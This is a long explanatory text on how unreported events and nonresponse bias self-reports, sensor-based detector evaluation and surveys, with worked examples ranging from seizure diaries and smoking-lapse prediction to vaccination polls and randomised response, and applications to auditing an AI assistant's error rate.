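Unanswered prompts are most harmful if they are missing not at random, meaning that whether a person responds depends on what they would have reported. This is hard to check, because researchers don't know the mood of someone who ignored a question about it. Many earlier studies used the answer to the previous prompt as a substitute, and their findings on mood and behaviour are inconsistent.

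Phones and watches can help in studying missed prompts because they collect data whether or not people answer. Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, used such data and surveys to predict which of 26,750 prompts sent to 592 people in Germany would be answered. The predictions worked, so the missing answers were not completely random, though this does not show that they bias every result. The best predictor was how often the person had answered before, followed by their surroundings, such as whether they were at home or at work.

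Missing reports are more likely to cause bias when whether people respond depends on the behaviour being studied. In *Feasibility and Utility of Multimodal Micro Ecological Momentary Assessment on a Smartwatch*, Le, Potter and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to name their posture or activity every five minutes for a week. Participants answered 72.4% of the prompts, and the share fell by about one percentage point a day. They answered less often when their heart rate was high, when they were away from home, and later in the day.

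A study that prompts people to report their activity can underestimate exercise if they answer less often while exercising. Suppose a person is active 10% of the time, and answers half of the prompts when active and three-quarters otherwise. Only 6.9% of the answers will then describe activity. If the person wears a watch that measures heart rate even at missed prompts, weighting the answers by heart rate would correct part of this, because a high heart rate often means that someone is exercising.

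Reinhardt, Mayen and Wilhelm (2024), in *Uncovering the Missing Pieces*, found a similar problem in a study of media use, well-being and school performance among 347 adolescents. Those with poorer grades missed more prompts, so nonresponse was related to one of the outcomes.

The evidence is stronger for events that people report themselves. In Zabler and colleagues' study, patients reported 71% of the seizures that began while they were awake and 44% of those that began during sleep. Patients with frequent seizures also reported a smaller share of them. In Pizarro and colleagues' study, patients taking valproate or zonisamide, two epilepsy drugs that can affect attention, were more likely to under-report, but the sample was too small to establish that the drugs were the cause. If a drug does make patients report a smaller share of their seizures, a trial that relies on diaries could make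 it look more effective than it is.

Diaries would still show correctly whether events were becoming more or less common if people always reported the same share of them. Viana, McWilliam and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Antiseizure Medication Change Using Ultra Long‐Term Electroencephalogram*, examined this with data from 65 people, some of whom had taken part in earlier studies. The EEG implants recorded 9,190 seizures, and the patients made 4,850 diary entries. After a change in medication, the implant and diary records differed 36% to 50% of the time on whether seizures had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

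That range probably exaggerates the problem. The main analysis counted a difference of a single seizure as a change, so small errors could produce a disagreement between diary and implant. Across all patients, the size of the change did not differ significantly between the diaries and the implants. The diaries may therefore be good enough to measure the average effect in a group but often be wrong about individuals.

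### Designing reports that can be corrected

The most useful addition to self-reports is an independent check of a random sample of periods with no reports. For an AI assistant, this means auditing conversations without complaints. The reporting rate is then the number of confirmed complaints divided by the estimated total of reported and unreported errors. The operator should estimate this rate separately for groups likely to report at different rates, and estimate it again after any change that might affect reporting.

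People shouldn't see the results of the check before they report, so that their reports stay independent of it. In *The impact of hypoglycaemia on daily functioning among adults with diabetes*, participants answered questions in an app three times a day for 70 days while wearing a glucose sensor whose readings they could not see. If they had seen the readings, some might have reported low blood sugar only because the sensor showed it.

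Clear instructions also help. Stone and colleagues describe a small study in which interviewers asked people which period they had in mind when they answered a question about the present moment. With minimal training, 68% said they had thought about the moment just before the call, as the researchers intended, compared with 98% with more extensive training. This is evidence that people understood the question, though it doesn't prove their answers were accurate.

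Making prompts easier to answer can introduce a new bias. The adolescents in *In the moment, out of reach?* missed early prompts mostly because they were asleep, late-morning ones because of school, and evening ones because of work. The paper suggests separate schedules for weekdays and weekends. But if researchers stop sending prompts during school or work, compliance rises while the sample becomes less representative, because those hours are never sampled. Allowing late answers has a similar drawback. *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?* warns that people may then choose which moments to report.

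Le and colleagues point out that stopping to answer a prompt can disrupt the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Detecting this reactivity requires a comparison group. Researchers could give everyone a sensor, send prompts to a random half, and compare how the two halves behave. Participants may also change their behaviour because they are wearing a sensor, which this comparison wouldn't detect because both halves wear one.

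Checking every report is rarely practical. Khayami and colleagues spent more than 300 hours turning spoken descriptions into labels, and got 322 hours of activity on which the reports and the sensor agreed. Discarding the rest would leave out much of the light activity that people fail to report. Researchers could estimate a reporting rate better by thoroughly checking a smaller random sample, including the cases where the reports and the sensor disagree.

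## How can a detector be evaluated when only some events are reported?

Suppose a company sells a watch that detects seizures, and its only evidence of how well the watch works is the diaries its customers keep. If customers never make false reports, every diary entry marks a real seizure, but a blank page could mean that the person had no seizure or that they didn't report one. In Viana and colleagues' implant study, people didn't report about half of their seizures. Researchers call such data positive-only labels. Under one strong assumption, these labels are enough to estimate the watch's recall, but not its precision.

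### When reporting is random

Suppose customers have 100 seizures while wearing a seizure-detecting watch. The watch catches 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so its recall and precision are both 80%. Customers report half of the seizures, and whether they report one has nothing to do with whether the watch caught it. On average, the watch caught 40 of the 50 reported seizures, which gives the correct recall of 80%. But only 40 of the 100 alarms match a report. If the company counts the other 60 as false, it calculates a precision of 40% instead of 80%.

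If people report a random fraction c of events, apparent precision is c times true precision. Recall stays correct because the counts of all events and of detected events shrink by the same factor.

The same thing happens if an operator tests an automatic judge against users' complaints. In the running example, 27% of the judge's flags are right. If users complain about a random 5% of errors, only 900 of its 67,000 flags have a matching complaint, so its apparent precision is 1.3%.

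A company that knows c can simply divide by it. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give an equivalent correction that uses the true event rate α, here the share of hours that contain a seizure:

precision = α × recall / q

where q is the share of all hours with an alarm. For the watch, this is 1% × 80% / 1% = 80%. The false positive rate is (q − α × recall)/(1 − α), or 0.2%, which matches the 20 false alarms in 9,900 hours without a seizure.

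Jain and colleagues also allow for false reports. Let β be the share of reports that are true and r the share of reports that coincide with an alarm. Then

recall = [(1 − α) × r − (1 − β) × q] / (β − α)

If a fifth of the diary entries are false, and the watch is no more likely to raise an alarm at those times than in any other hour without a seizure, r is only 64%. The formula recovers the true recall of 80%.

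### Why the reports don't reveal the event rate

The company knows that customers reported 50 seizures, that the watch caught 80% of those, and that it raised 100 alarms. These figures fit 100 seizures and a precision of 80%. They also fit 50 seizures, all reported, with 40 true alarms and a precision of 40%, or 125 seizures with every alarm true. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and a longer study with the same kind of labels would not narrow the range.

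A detector that gives each hour a score provides more information, but only with a further assumption. Suppose 10 of the 50 reported seizures (20%) got the highest possible score, and 20 hours in total got that score. If all 20 hours contained seizures, they make up 20% of all seizures, so there were 100. But if brushing one's teeth can also produce the highest score, and only 15 of the 20 hours contained seizures, there were 75 seizures and the precision is 60%. To rule this out, the method assumes irreducibility, which means roughly that some signals occur only during real events. Without this assumption, the method gives only an upper limit on the event rate.

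Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on 12 public datasets by hiding most of the labels. They estimated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The corrections generally helped, even with an estimated event rate. One exception was a dataset called Bank, where the true AUC was 0.884 and treating all unlabelled cases as negative gave 0.842. The corrected figure was off by only 0.007 on average with the true event rate, but by 0.09 to 0.12 with an estimated rate, more than twice the error of making no correction. A company that has no outside estimate of the event rate should therefore report a range of precisions.

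### When people report severe events more often

Recall measured on reports is correct only if the reported events are as easy to detect as the unreported ones. That is unlikely if people mostly report severe events, because severe events tend to produce stronger signals. Suppose there are 50 severe events and 50 mild ones. The detector catches 95% of the severe events and 50% of the mild ones, while people report 90% of the severe events and 10% of the mild ones. The table shows the expected numbers if detection and reporting are independent within each group.

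| | Events | Detected | Reported | Reported and detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 47.5 | 45 | 42.75 |
| Mild | 50 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| All | 100 | 72.5 | 50 | 45.25 |

True recall is 72.5%, but recall on reported events is 45.25/50, or 90.5%. The detector misses 27.5 events, of which only 4.75 are reported.

The bias also affects precision. If the detector also raises 20 false alarms, it raises 92.5 alarms in total, and its true precision is 78%. Apparent precision is 45.25/92.5, or 49%. Dividing by the overall reporting rate of 50% gives 98%, so the company would conclude that almost none of the alarms are false.

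Reports can also hide an improvement. If a software update raised the detection of mild events from 50% to 80%, true recall would rise by 15 points, to 87.5%, but recall on reported events would rise by only three points, to 93.5%.

If people rate the severity of what they report, the company can calculate recall separately for severe and mild events. Here that gives the correct 95% and 50%. To combine them into an overall recall, the company needs to know the true mix of events or the reporting rate in each group. If it knows the reporting rates, it can weight each severe report by 1/0.9 and each mild one by 1/0.1, as in a stratified audit, and recover the overall recall of 72.5%. But the weighted estimate relies on about five mild reports, each counted ten times.

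*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (2026) used cameras to monitor patients with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. Routine reporting, which included what patients said and what staff saw or heard, captured only 28.4% of the falls confirmed on video. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that some patients had got up again before staff arrived. If so, a detector evaluated only against routine reports would be tested mostly on falls that left someone on the floor, which are probably the easiest to recognise.

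### Reports with the wrong time

Evaluators also have to decide which report belongs to which alarm. As in the seizure study, widening the matching window catches more late reports but also matches more reports to unrelated alarms by chance.

Suppose a detector raises five false alarms at random times in a 16-hour day. The chance that at least one falls within five minutes of an arbitrary moment is about 5%, but the chance that one falls within an hour is 46%. If any alarm within an hour of a report counts as a match, a detector that raises only false alarms would therefore appear to have a recall of 46%. If a real detector matches 80% of reports under the same rule and also raises five false alarms a day, its recall is nearer (80 − 46)/(100 − 46), or 63%. Evaluators can estimate how often reports match by chance by moving each report to the same time on another day and counting the matches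 again.

Plotting the number of matches against the width of the window also helps. In *Collecting, detecting, and handling non-wear intervals in longitudinal light exposure data* (2026), participants pressed a button when they took off or put on a light sensor, and recorded this in a log. Most presses came within one to six minutes of the log entry, and widening the window further added no matches, probably because the remaining log entries had no button press. If matches keep increasing as the window widens, either the reported times are very inaccurate or the extra matches are coincidences.

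Another approach is to model the timing errors. Adams and Marlin (2016), in *Learning Time Series Detection Models from Temporally Imprecise Labels*, studied data in which smokers wore a chest band that measured breathing, while an observer pressed a phone button at each puff. The task was to decide which breaths were puffs. Their model has three parts:

1. A classifier gives the probability that each breath is a puff.
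2. Each puff produces a button press with some probability, which allows for missed presses. Other breaths can also produce one, which allows for spurious presses.
3. The time of each press follows a normal distribution around the time of the breath, possibly with a constant delay.

The model adds up the probabilities of all the ways to assign presses to breaths in the same order, rather than using a single match for each press. Training finds the settings that make the recorded times most probable. After training, the classifier works without the other two parts.

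Adams and Marlin used two datasets with 484 puffs among about 11,300 breaths, from 43 smoking sessions. Researchers had matched the presses to breaths by hand, which provided reference labels. When Adams and Marlin added timing errors twice as large as the real ones, assigning each press to the nearest breath labeled only 65% of the true puffs as positive. On the observers' real timestamps, their model clearly beat both nearest-breath matching and a method that uses only whether a stretch of breaths contains a press.

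It also beat a classifier trained on the hand-matched labels, which is surprising because those labels were also the reference in the test. Adams and Marlin suggest that the model may have corrected mistakes in the hand matching. They also suggest that it did better because it could treat puff-like breaths without a press as missed puffs, which raised recall a lot and lowered precision slightly.

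Adams and Marlin still needed good labels for the method, because they used the hand-matched ones to tune its settings. An observer's button presses are also much more precise than a smoker's memory of when they last smoked.

### Predicting smoking lapses

In *mRisk*, Ullah, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) had to deal with both unreported events and inaccurate event times. They wanted to predict smoking lapses in people who had just quit, so that a phone could offer help beforehand. Their data cover 1,012 days from 92 people in a US city, who wore a chest band and wrist sensors and carried a phone that recorded their location. The model, mRisk, uses signs of stress, physical activity and visits to places associated with smoking to estimate the risk of a lapse in an upcoming 60-minute window.

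Ullah and colleagues counted a lapse as confirmed only if an existing smoking detector, puffMarker, detected it and the participant also reported it. Neither source was good enough alone, because puffMarker could mistake eating popcorn for smoking and participants' answers to phone surveys placed a cigarette only within a two-hour period. Of the 92 participants, 56 had a confirmed lapse.

There were no confirmed low-risk periods. A period without a confirmed lapse might contain a lapse that the sensor or the person missed. Even a perfect record of every cigarette wouldn't confirm that a period was low-risk, because someone can be close to smoking and resist.

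### How mRisk learns without negative labels

Ordinary training would treat all the unlabelled periods as low-risk. Ullah and colleagues designed a "rare positive" loss function instead, which training tries to minimise:

loss = 0.5 × P + (R − ε)²

P measures how spread out the confirmed high-risk periods are in the model's internal representation. R is the share of unlabelled periods that fall inside the same cluster as the confirmed ones, and ε is the share the researchers expect to be high-risk. The first term pulls the confirmed periods together, and the second stops the model from putting everything in one cluster. The researchers added this loss, with a weight of 0.2, to a standard classification loss.

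They tried several values of ε and chose 35%, which gave the tightest and most consistent clusters. The resulting R was 24.7%. As a rough check, they calculated that the two-hour periods in which people reported smoking but puffMarker missed it made up 17.8% of the unlabelled time. The two figures are similar in size, but neither measures how common high risk is. A tight cluster doesn't show that ε is right, just as the seizure reports, which fit any number of seizures from 50 to 125, don't show how many occurred.

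### What mRisk's results can show

Without negative labels, Ullah and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, so they reported the share of time their model flagged as high-risk. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the confirmed lapses, their best model flagged 24.5% of periods. Flagging the same share of periods at random would catch only 24.5% of lapses on average, so the model clearly did better than chance.

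The model's precision depends on the unknown share of periods that are high-risk. By Jain and colleagues' formula, precision is 33% if that share is 10%, and 65% if it is 20%. The 35% share assumed in training doesn't fit these results, because to catch 80% of high-risk periods the model would have to flag at least 28% of the time, which is more often than it does. Either the true share is lower, or the model catches a smaller share of the unconfirmed high-risk periods than of the confirmed ones.

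The main result comes from a simulation in which the phone offers help whenever the risk crosses a threshold, but at most once an hour. With 5.5 offers a day, 85% of confirmed lapses came within an hour after an offer. A simpler machine-learning model reached 75%. Participants wore the chest band for 14.6 hours a day on average, so a timer making 5.5 evenly spaced offers would catch about 38% of lapses within an hour after an offer.

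The 85% is probably somewhat optimistic. Ullah and colleagues chose 5.5 offers because the hit rate rose most at that point, and divided participants into four groups because that gave the best results. The figure was 81% with two, six or eight groups, and 77% without grouping. Each prediction came from a model trained on other participants, which is good practice but doesn't correct for choosing the best of several results. The special loss function contributed little of the gain, raising the hit rate from 71% to 74% when averaged over different numbers of offers.

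These figures cover only lapses that happened while the sensors were working, that puffMarker recognised and that people admitted. Ullah and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 615 two-hour periods in which people had reported smoking but puffMarker had detected nothing. An offer counted as a hit if the hour after it overlapped with the first part of the period. The hit rate was 78% when that part was defined as the first 60 minutes and 98% when it was defined as the first 100 minutes.

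We can learn very little about the model from this test because the matching rule is so loose. A timer that made an offer every 2 hours and 40 minutes would score about 75% and 100%. Some of the hits may also have come after the cigarette, since nobody knows when in the two hours the person smoked. The paper warns that these figures may be too high.

The model's average risk score peaked 44 minutes before a confirmed lapse and had fallen below its usual level by the time of the lapse. This suggests there is time to step in, but the timing may partly come from the labels. The model was trained to give high scores when a lapse was due in a later 60-minute window, so we would expect its score to peak some time before the lapse. The study also made no offers of help, so we can't tell from it whether an offer would have prevented any lapses.

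### Recent tests in daily life

An operator can ask users whether each alarm was correct. Bold, Mestre and colleagues (2025) did this in *Feasibility and efficacy of a real-time smoking intervention using wearable technology*, a trial in which 18 people trying to quit wore a wristband for eight weeks. Whenever it detected smoking, their phones asked whether they were really smoking. They confirmed 89.4% of the detections, rejected 10.5% and left fewer than 1% unanswered. Because people could answer "no", the researchers had labels for false alarms too and could estimate precision without knowing how often people smoked.

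These answers are still self-reports. Across the whole trial, including the control group, five people said they had gone a week without smoking, but a breath test confirmed this for only three of them.

Recall is much harder to measure this way, because the band doesn't prompt the wearer when it misses a cigarette. Seventeen of the 18 participants added missed cigarettes by hand, but Bold and colleagues don't report how many the participants added or forgot. Suppose a band detects 70 of 100 cigarettes and the wearer confirms all 70 but adds only 10 of the 30 it missed. The app's records then give a recall of 70/80, or 88%, when the true figure is 70%. Participants also wore the band for only 8.5 hours a day on average, so it couldn't detect the many cigarettes they smoked without it.

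Published specificity figures can also be misleading. *Presenting and Evaluating a Smartwatch-Based Intervention for Smoking Relapse (StopWatch)* (Stone, Essery and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 88%, but it defines specificity as the share of detections that were really smoking, which is precision. True specificity is not very informative for a continuous recording, because it depends on how the evaluator divides up the time. Two false alarms in 16 hours without smoking give a specificity of 87.5% if the unit is an hour and 99.8% if it is a minute. False alarms per day are easier to interpret.

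A detector's false-alarm rate has to be measured in everyday use. In *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (2025), a model using wrist and hip sensors beat single-sensor models in controlled tests but raised more false alarms in real use. Users of the smoking detector in *A Robust Cross-Platform Solution With the Sense2Quit System* (2025) got frequent false alerts from everyday movements such as eating, yawning and answering the phone. *A Scoping Review of Sensor-Based Capture of Eating and Drinking Occasions* (Wang, Allman-Farinelli and colleagues, 2025) covered 52 devices that detect eating or drinking. Only 10 fell short of the review's 80% accuracy standard, but 31 had been tested on only a limited range of foods or behaviours.

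Some studies ask people about every day, so they also collect reports of days when nothing happened. *Use of Wearable Transdermal Alcohol Sensors for Monitoring Alcohol Consumption After Detoxification* (2025) compared people's reports of their drinking with readings from a sensor that measures alcohol through the skin.

| | Sensor: drinking | Sensor: no drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Person reported drinking | 139 days | 39 days |
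| Person reported no drinking | 31 days | 179 days |

If the self-reports were entirely correct, the sensor's recall would be 139/178, or 78%, and its precision 139/170, or 82%. But the 31 days when only the sensor recorded drinking may include both drinking the person concealed and false readings from aftershave or hand sanitiser. If all 31 were real, precision would be 100% and recall 81%. The 39 days when only the person reported drinking may include days when they had taken the sensor off or drunk very little. Drinking that neither source recorded would lower the sensor's recall.

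Combining a sensor with reports can also create a circular reference label. *Higher amounts of habitual physical activity changes the relationship between hot flashes and subclinical cardiovascular disease risk* (2025) describes a monitor that detects hot flashes from a rise in skin conductance. When a rise had the right shape but was slightly too small, the researchers counted it only if the woman had reported a hot flash. This rule is sensible for counting hot flashes, but it would inflate an estimate of the share that women report. Suppose women report half of 50 clear hot flashes and half of 20 weak ones. The combined record contains all 50 clear hot flashes but only the 10 weak ones that were reported. Women reported 35 of these 60, so the reporting rate appears to be 58% instead of 50%.

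## How do surveys correct for who answers and what they conceal?

Surveys and user ratings can suffer from both selection bias due to non-response and response bias. These need different remedies, because weighting can't correct untruthful answers and a promise of anonymity does little to make an unrepresentative group of respondents more representative.

### How non-response becomes error

Suppose users rate 20,000 of the assistant's 1,000,000 conversations, and every rating is accurate. They rate 1,380 of the 20,000 bad conversations (6.9%) and 18,620 of the 980,000 good ones (1.9%). The error rate among rated conversations is 1,380/20,000, or 6.9%, when the true rate is 2%. (The two 6.9% figures match only because there happen to be as many ratings as bad conversations.)

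Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that three quantities determine the size of such an error. Let R be 1 if a user rated the conversation and 0 if not, let Y be 1 if the conversation is bad and 0 if not, and let f be the share of conversations with a rating. Writing E for an average over all million conversations, the average of Y among rated conversations is E(RY)/f. Its distance from the truth is

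error = E(RY)/f − E(Y) = [E(RY) − E(R)E(Y)]/f = Cov(R, Y)/f

The covariance is the correlation ρ between R and Y multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and that of Y is σ, so

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is 0.02, which makes the middle term √49, or 7. The standard deviation σ is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14, and ρ is 0.05. The error is 0.05 × 7 × 0.14 = 0.049, which is the whole gap between 2% and 6.9%.

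Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. A correlation of 0.05 here means that users are 3.6 times as likely to leave a rating after a bad conversation as after a good one. When both ratings and errors are rare, even a strong bias can produce a small correlation. If users never rated a bad conversation, ρ would be only −0.02, but the estimated error rate would be zero.

The formula also gives an effective sample size, which is the number of random checks that would be equally accurate. A random sample of n conversations has a variance of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the squared error above and solving for n gives

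effective sample size = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For the assistant, this is 0.0204/0.0025, so the 20,000 ratings are as informative as about eight random checks. If users rated half of all conversations and the correlation stayed at 0.05, the 500,000 ratings would be as informative as 400 random checks.

Random sampling works so well because it keeps ρ tiny. In a random sample from N cases, ρ is typically about 1/√N, or 0.001 for a million conversations. Nothing keeps ρ that small when users choose whether to leave a rating. If the assistant grew to 100 million conversations a month and users kept the same habits, the operator would receive two million ratings and still get 6.9%. The confidence interval would be ten times narrower, but the ratings would still be only as informative as eight random checks. Meng calls this false confidence from larger datasets the Big Data Paradox.

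The operator can't calculate ρ from the ratings alone, because they contain no information about unrated conversations. It needs a random audit or some other outside figure.

### The vaccination surveys

Researchers can rarely check survey results against an outside figure, but in 2021 they could for covid-19 vaccination. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys with official counts of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

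| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 |

The CDC's counts weren't perfect, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate would still be between 14 and 20 points too high. The Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. By Meng's formula, a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey is enough to produce a 17-point overestimate. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Household Pulse intervals missed it in nearly every wave.

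The surveys recruited people differently. Facebook invited its own active users, and the Census Bureau contacted households for which it had an email address or mobile number. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. In one March wave, only 21 respondents came from this offline group, but dropping them raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

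A small sample does not guarantee quality. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, objected that a survey can estimate a national level poorly and still be useful for other purposes. It put the Facebook survey's effective sample size for deciding where to send resources at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The objection has some merit, because a bias that is similar everywhere largely cancels out in comparisons. Suppose the assistant's error rate falls from 2% to 1% while users go on rating 6.9% of bad conversations and 1.9% of good ones. The raw estimate also roughly halves, from 6.9% to 3.5%, although both figures are far too high.

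But the bias in the vaccination surveys changed over time, and both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Their rankings of the states agreed poorly with the CDC's in March, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.26, and much better in May, at 0.78 and 0.74. Someone using the March data to decide which states needed help would often have chosen the wrong ones.

### Reusing a correlation from the past

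If people's response habits are stable, an analyst can measure ρ once and use it to correct later surveys. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) tried this on a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The pollsters had drawn a target sample from census data and matched each person in it with a similar member of an online panel. The survey still underestimated Donald Trump's support in every state. State samples of 85 to 4,222 people had effective sizes of 12 to 22.

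Chooi took the average correlation from the 2016 version of the survey and subtracted the error it implied. This reduced the typical error in estimates of Trump's vote share from 13 percentage points to 5. The method needed only information available before the election, but it worked because the correlation had hardly changed in eight years. Chooi warns that the correlation may change in future, especially if the pollsters change how they recruit.

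The method is also harder to apply to rare errors. In the example where the assistant's error rate halves, ρ falls from 0.05 to 0.036 even though users' behavior doesn't change. Subtracting the estimation error implied by the old correlation would give an estimate of about zero when the true rate is 1%.

### Weighting the answers

Most surveys try to correct for non-response by weighting. Suppose a consulting firm asks its 10,000 employees whether they sent work containing an AI mistake to a client in the past year. Of the 2,000 who use AI heavily, 30% have done so, compared with 5% of the other 8,000, so the true share across the firm is 10%.

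If 60% of heavy users and 20% of the others answer, the firm gets 2,800 answers, and 15.7% of them report a mistake. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the workforce gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Survey researchers call this post-stratification. It assumes that, within each group, people who answer resemble those who don't.

That assumption fails if embarrassment makes people who made a mistake half as likely to answer as colleagues in the same group. The firm then gets 2,580 answers, and 220 of them (8.5%) report a mistake. Post-stratification lowers the estimate to 5.6%, further from the true rate. The raw figure was closer because the overrepresentation of heavy users partly offset the missing reports of mistakes, and weighting corrected only the overrepresentation.

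Estimated response weights extend the idea to many characteristics at once. The firm fits a model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts each employee's probability of answering from their job, age, AI use and anything else it knows about every employee. It then applies Horvitz–Thompson weighting, using these estimated probabilities in place of known ones. The method relies on the same assumption as post-stratification, and the model of who answers also has to be right. If some kinds of employee almost never answer, the few who answer get very large weights.

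Weighting therefore reduces precision. Survey researchers usually measure the loss with Kish's effective sample size, n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The 75,000 responses to a wave of the Household Pulse had an effective sample size of about 16,000. But as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, Kish's formula doesn't account for any selection bias that remains after weighting. Meng's formula, which includes that bias, can give a far smaller effective sample size for the same survey.

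The vaccination surveys show how much bias can remain after weighting. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The reweighted estimate was two points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high. Most of the difference therefore came from how the surveys recruited people.

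### Small groups and multilevel models

Post-stratification fails when there are too many groups. Dividing Americans by state, sex, six age bands and four levels of education gives 2,400 groups, so a survey of 1,000 people leaves most of them empty. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) first uses a regression to estimate the rate in every group, pulling the estimates for groups with few respondents towards those for similar groups. It then weights each estimate by the group's share of the population, as in ordinary post-stratification.

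How far the model pulls an estimate depends on how much data the group has and how much groups usually differ. Suppose two of four respondents in one of the firm's offices report a mistake, while the rate in similar offices averages 10%. If true rates in such offices typically differ by about five percentage points, the office's own data get a weight of about 0.1. The estimate is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%.

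MRP makes estimates for small groups much less noisy, but it still assumes that people who answer resemble the others in their group. It also requires the size of every group, which can be a problem. Political partisanship predicts both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys, but the two large vaccination surveys had no question about it, and there is no definitive count of partisans in the population to use for weighting. Bradley and colleagues leave open whether MRP on a small, good survey would give better local estimates than a large, biased survey.

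### Modelling the people who stay silent

Selection models allow willingness to answer to depend on the answer itself. The best known is the one James Heckman published in 1979. It has one equation for whether a person responds and another for the outcome, and lets the unexplained parts of the two be correlated. If both unexplained parts follow a normal distribution, the average among respondents is

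μ + b × λ

where μ is the average for everyone, b measures how strongly the outcome is related to willingness to answer, and λ depends only on the response rate. It is 1.40 when 20% of people respond, 0.64 when 60% do, and zero when everyone does.

The firm could use this model to estimate how many minutes a week its staff spend fixing AI mistakes. Suppose it offers a random half of them a payment for answering. Without the payment, 20% respond and report 68 minutes on average. With it, 60% respond and report 53. Solving 68 = μ + 1.40b and 53 = μ + 0.64b gives μ, the average for all staff, as about 40 minutes.

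The estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the payment persuades an extra 40% of staff to answer and deters no one, these extra respondents must average about 46 minutes. Another 40% never answered, and their estimated average of about 21 minutes comes entirely from the assumed normal distribution. If they were like the extra respondents, the average for all staff would be 50 minutes.

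The method also needs a variable that changes whether people respond without affecting the outcome or what they report. A randomly assigned payment is a good candidate, although it could make people answer less carefully. Without such a variable, the model can separate non-response from the outcome only through its assumptions about the shape of the distributions, and I would put little trust in the result.

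### Following up a random sample of non-responders

The most reliable remedy is to choose some of the non-responders at random and try very hard to get their answers. In the example with embarrassed employees, 7,420 people didn't answer the firm's survey. The firm picks 400 of them at random, and interviewers call, visit and reschedule until all 400 have answered. Forty-two of them (10.5%) report a mistake. The estimated total is 220 + 7,420 × 10.5% = 999 people, or 10% of the workforce, with a 95% interval from about 7.8% to 12.2%.

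With the follow-up, the firm doesn't need to model why people stayed silent, because the sample includes embarrassed people in proportion to their numbers. But this works only if nearly everyone in the sample answers. If interviewers reach just 200 of the 400, the firm still knows nothing about the 37% of its workforce that the other 200 represent. It can report worst-case bounds, or assume that the people it couldn't reach resemble those it did. On a fixed budget, pursuing 100 people persistently is usually better than sending another reminder to 1,000.

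Following up by phone may fix the non-response but make the answers less honest. An employee who ignored an anonymous form may be even less willing to admit a mistake to an interviewer.

### Why people give wrong answers

Social desirability bias arises when people give the answer that makes them look good. They may deny cheating or claim to have voted. The bias depends on what the people around them approve of, so one group can overreport the same behavior that another underreports.

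People can misremember events without meaning to deceive. They can leave out events or get the time wrong, as with the diaries of seizures and cigarettes, and in a survey about last month they may include events from earlier months. Asking about a short, clearly marked period reduces forgetting. Asking the same people twice helps with misdated events, because the interviewer can discard anything they reported the first time.

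The methods below protect people who would rather not tell the truth. They can't help someone who has forgotten it or who never noticed that the AI was wrong, so it is worth finding out which problem a survey has.

### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. A firm can use it by having each employee privately spin a pointer, which lands on "I have sent a client an AI mistake" with probability p and on "I have not sent a client an AI mistake" otherwise. The employee says only "true" or "false", so the firm never learns which statement they were answering.

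If θ is the share of employees who have sent a mistake, the share who say "true" is

a = pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (a + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

Suppose p is 75%, and 600 of 2,000 employees (30%) say "true". The estimated share who have sent a mistake is (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5, or 10%. Someone who says "true" has only a 25% chance of having sent a mistake, so the answer reveals little about that person.

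The privacy makes the estimate much less precise. The estimate's standard error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 2,000 honest answers to a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about nine times as many people. Setting p closer to 100% makes the estimate more precise but protects people less, and when p is 50% the answers contain no information.

Several variants are easier to use. In the forced-response version, each person flips a coin or rolls dice, and certain results require them to say "yes" whatever the truth is. In the crosswise model, people get a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in the first week of January, and say only whether their two answers are the same. The harmless question replaces the spinner, and the formula has the same form as Warner's.

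All these formulas assume that people follow the instructions. In Warner's design and the crosswise model, someone who picks an answer at random adds, on average, half a person to the estimated number of guilty people. If nobody has done anything wrong but 20% answer at random, the estimate will be 10%. *Nothing but the truth?* notes that these false positives inflate crosswise estimates especially when the true rate is zero or very low.

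### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. Half of the employees, chosen at random, get a list of harmless statements and say how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.0, the estimate is again 10%.

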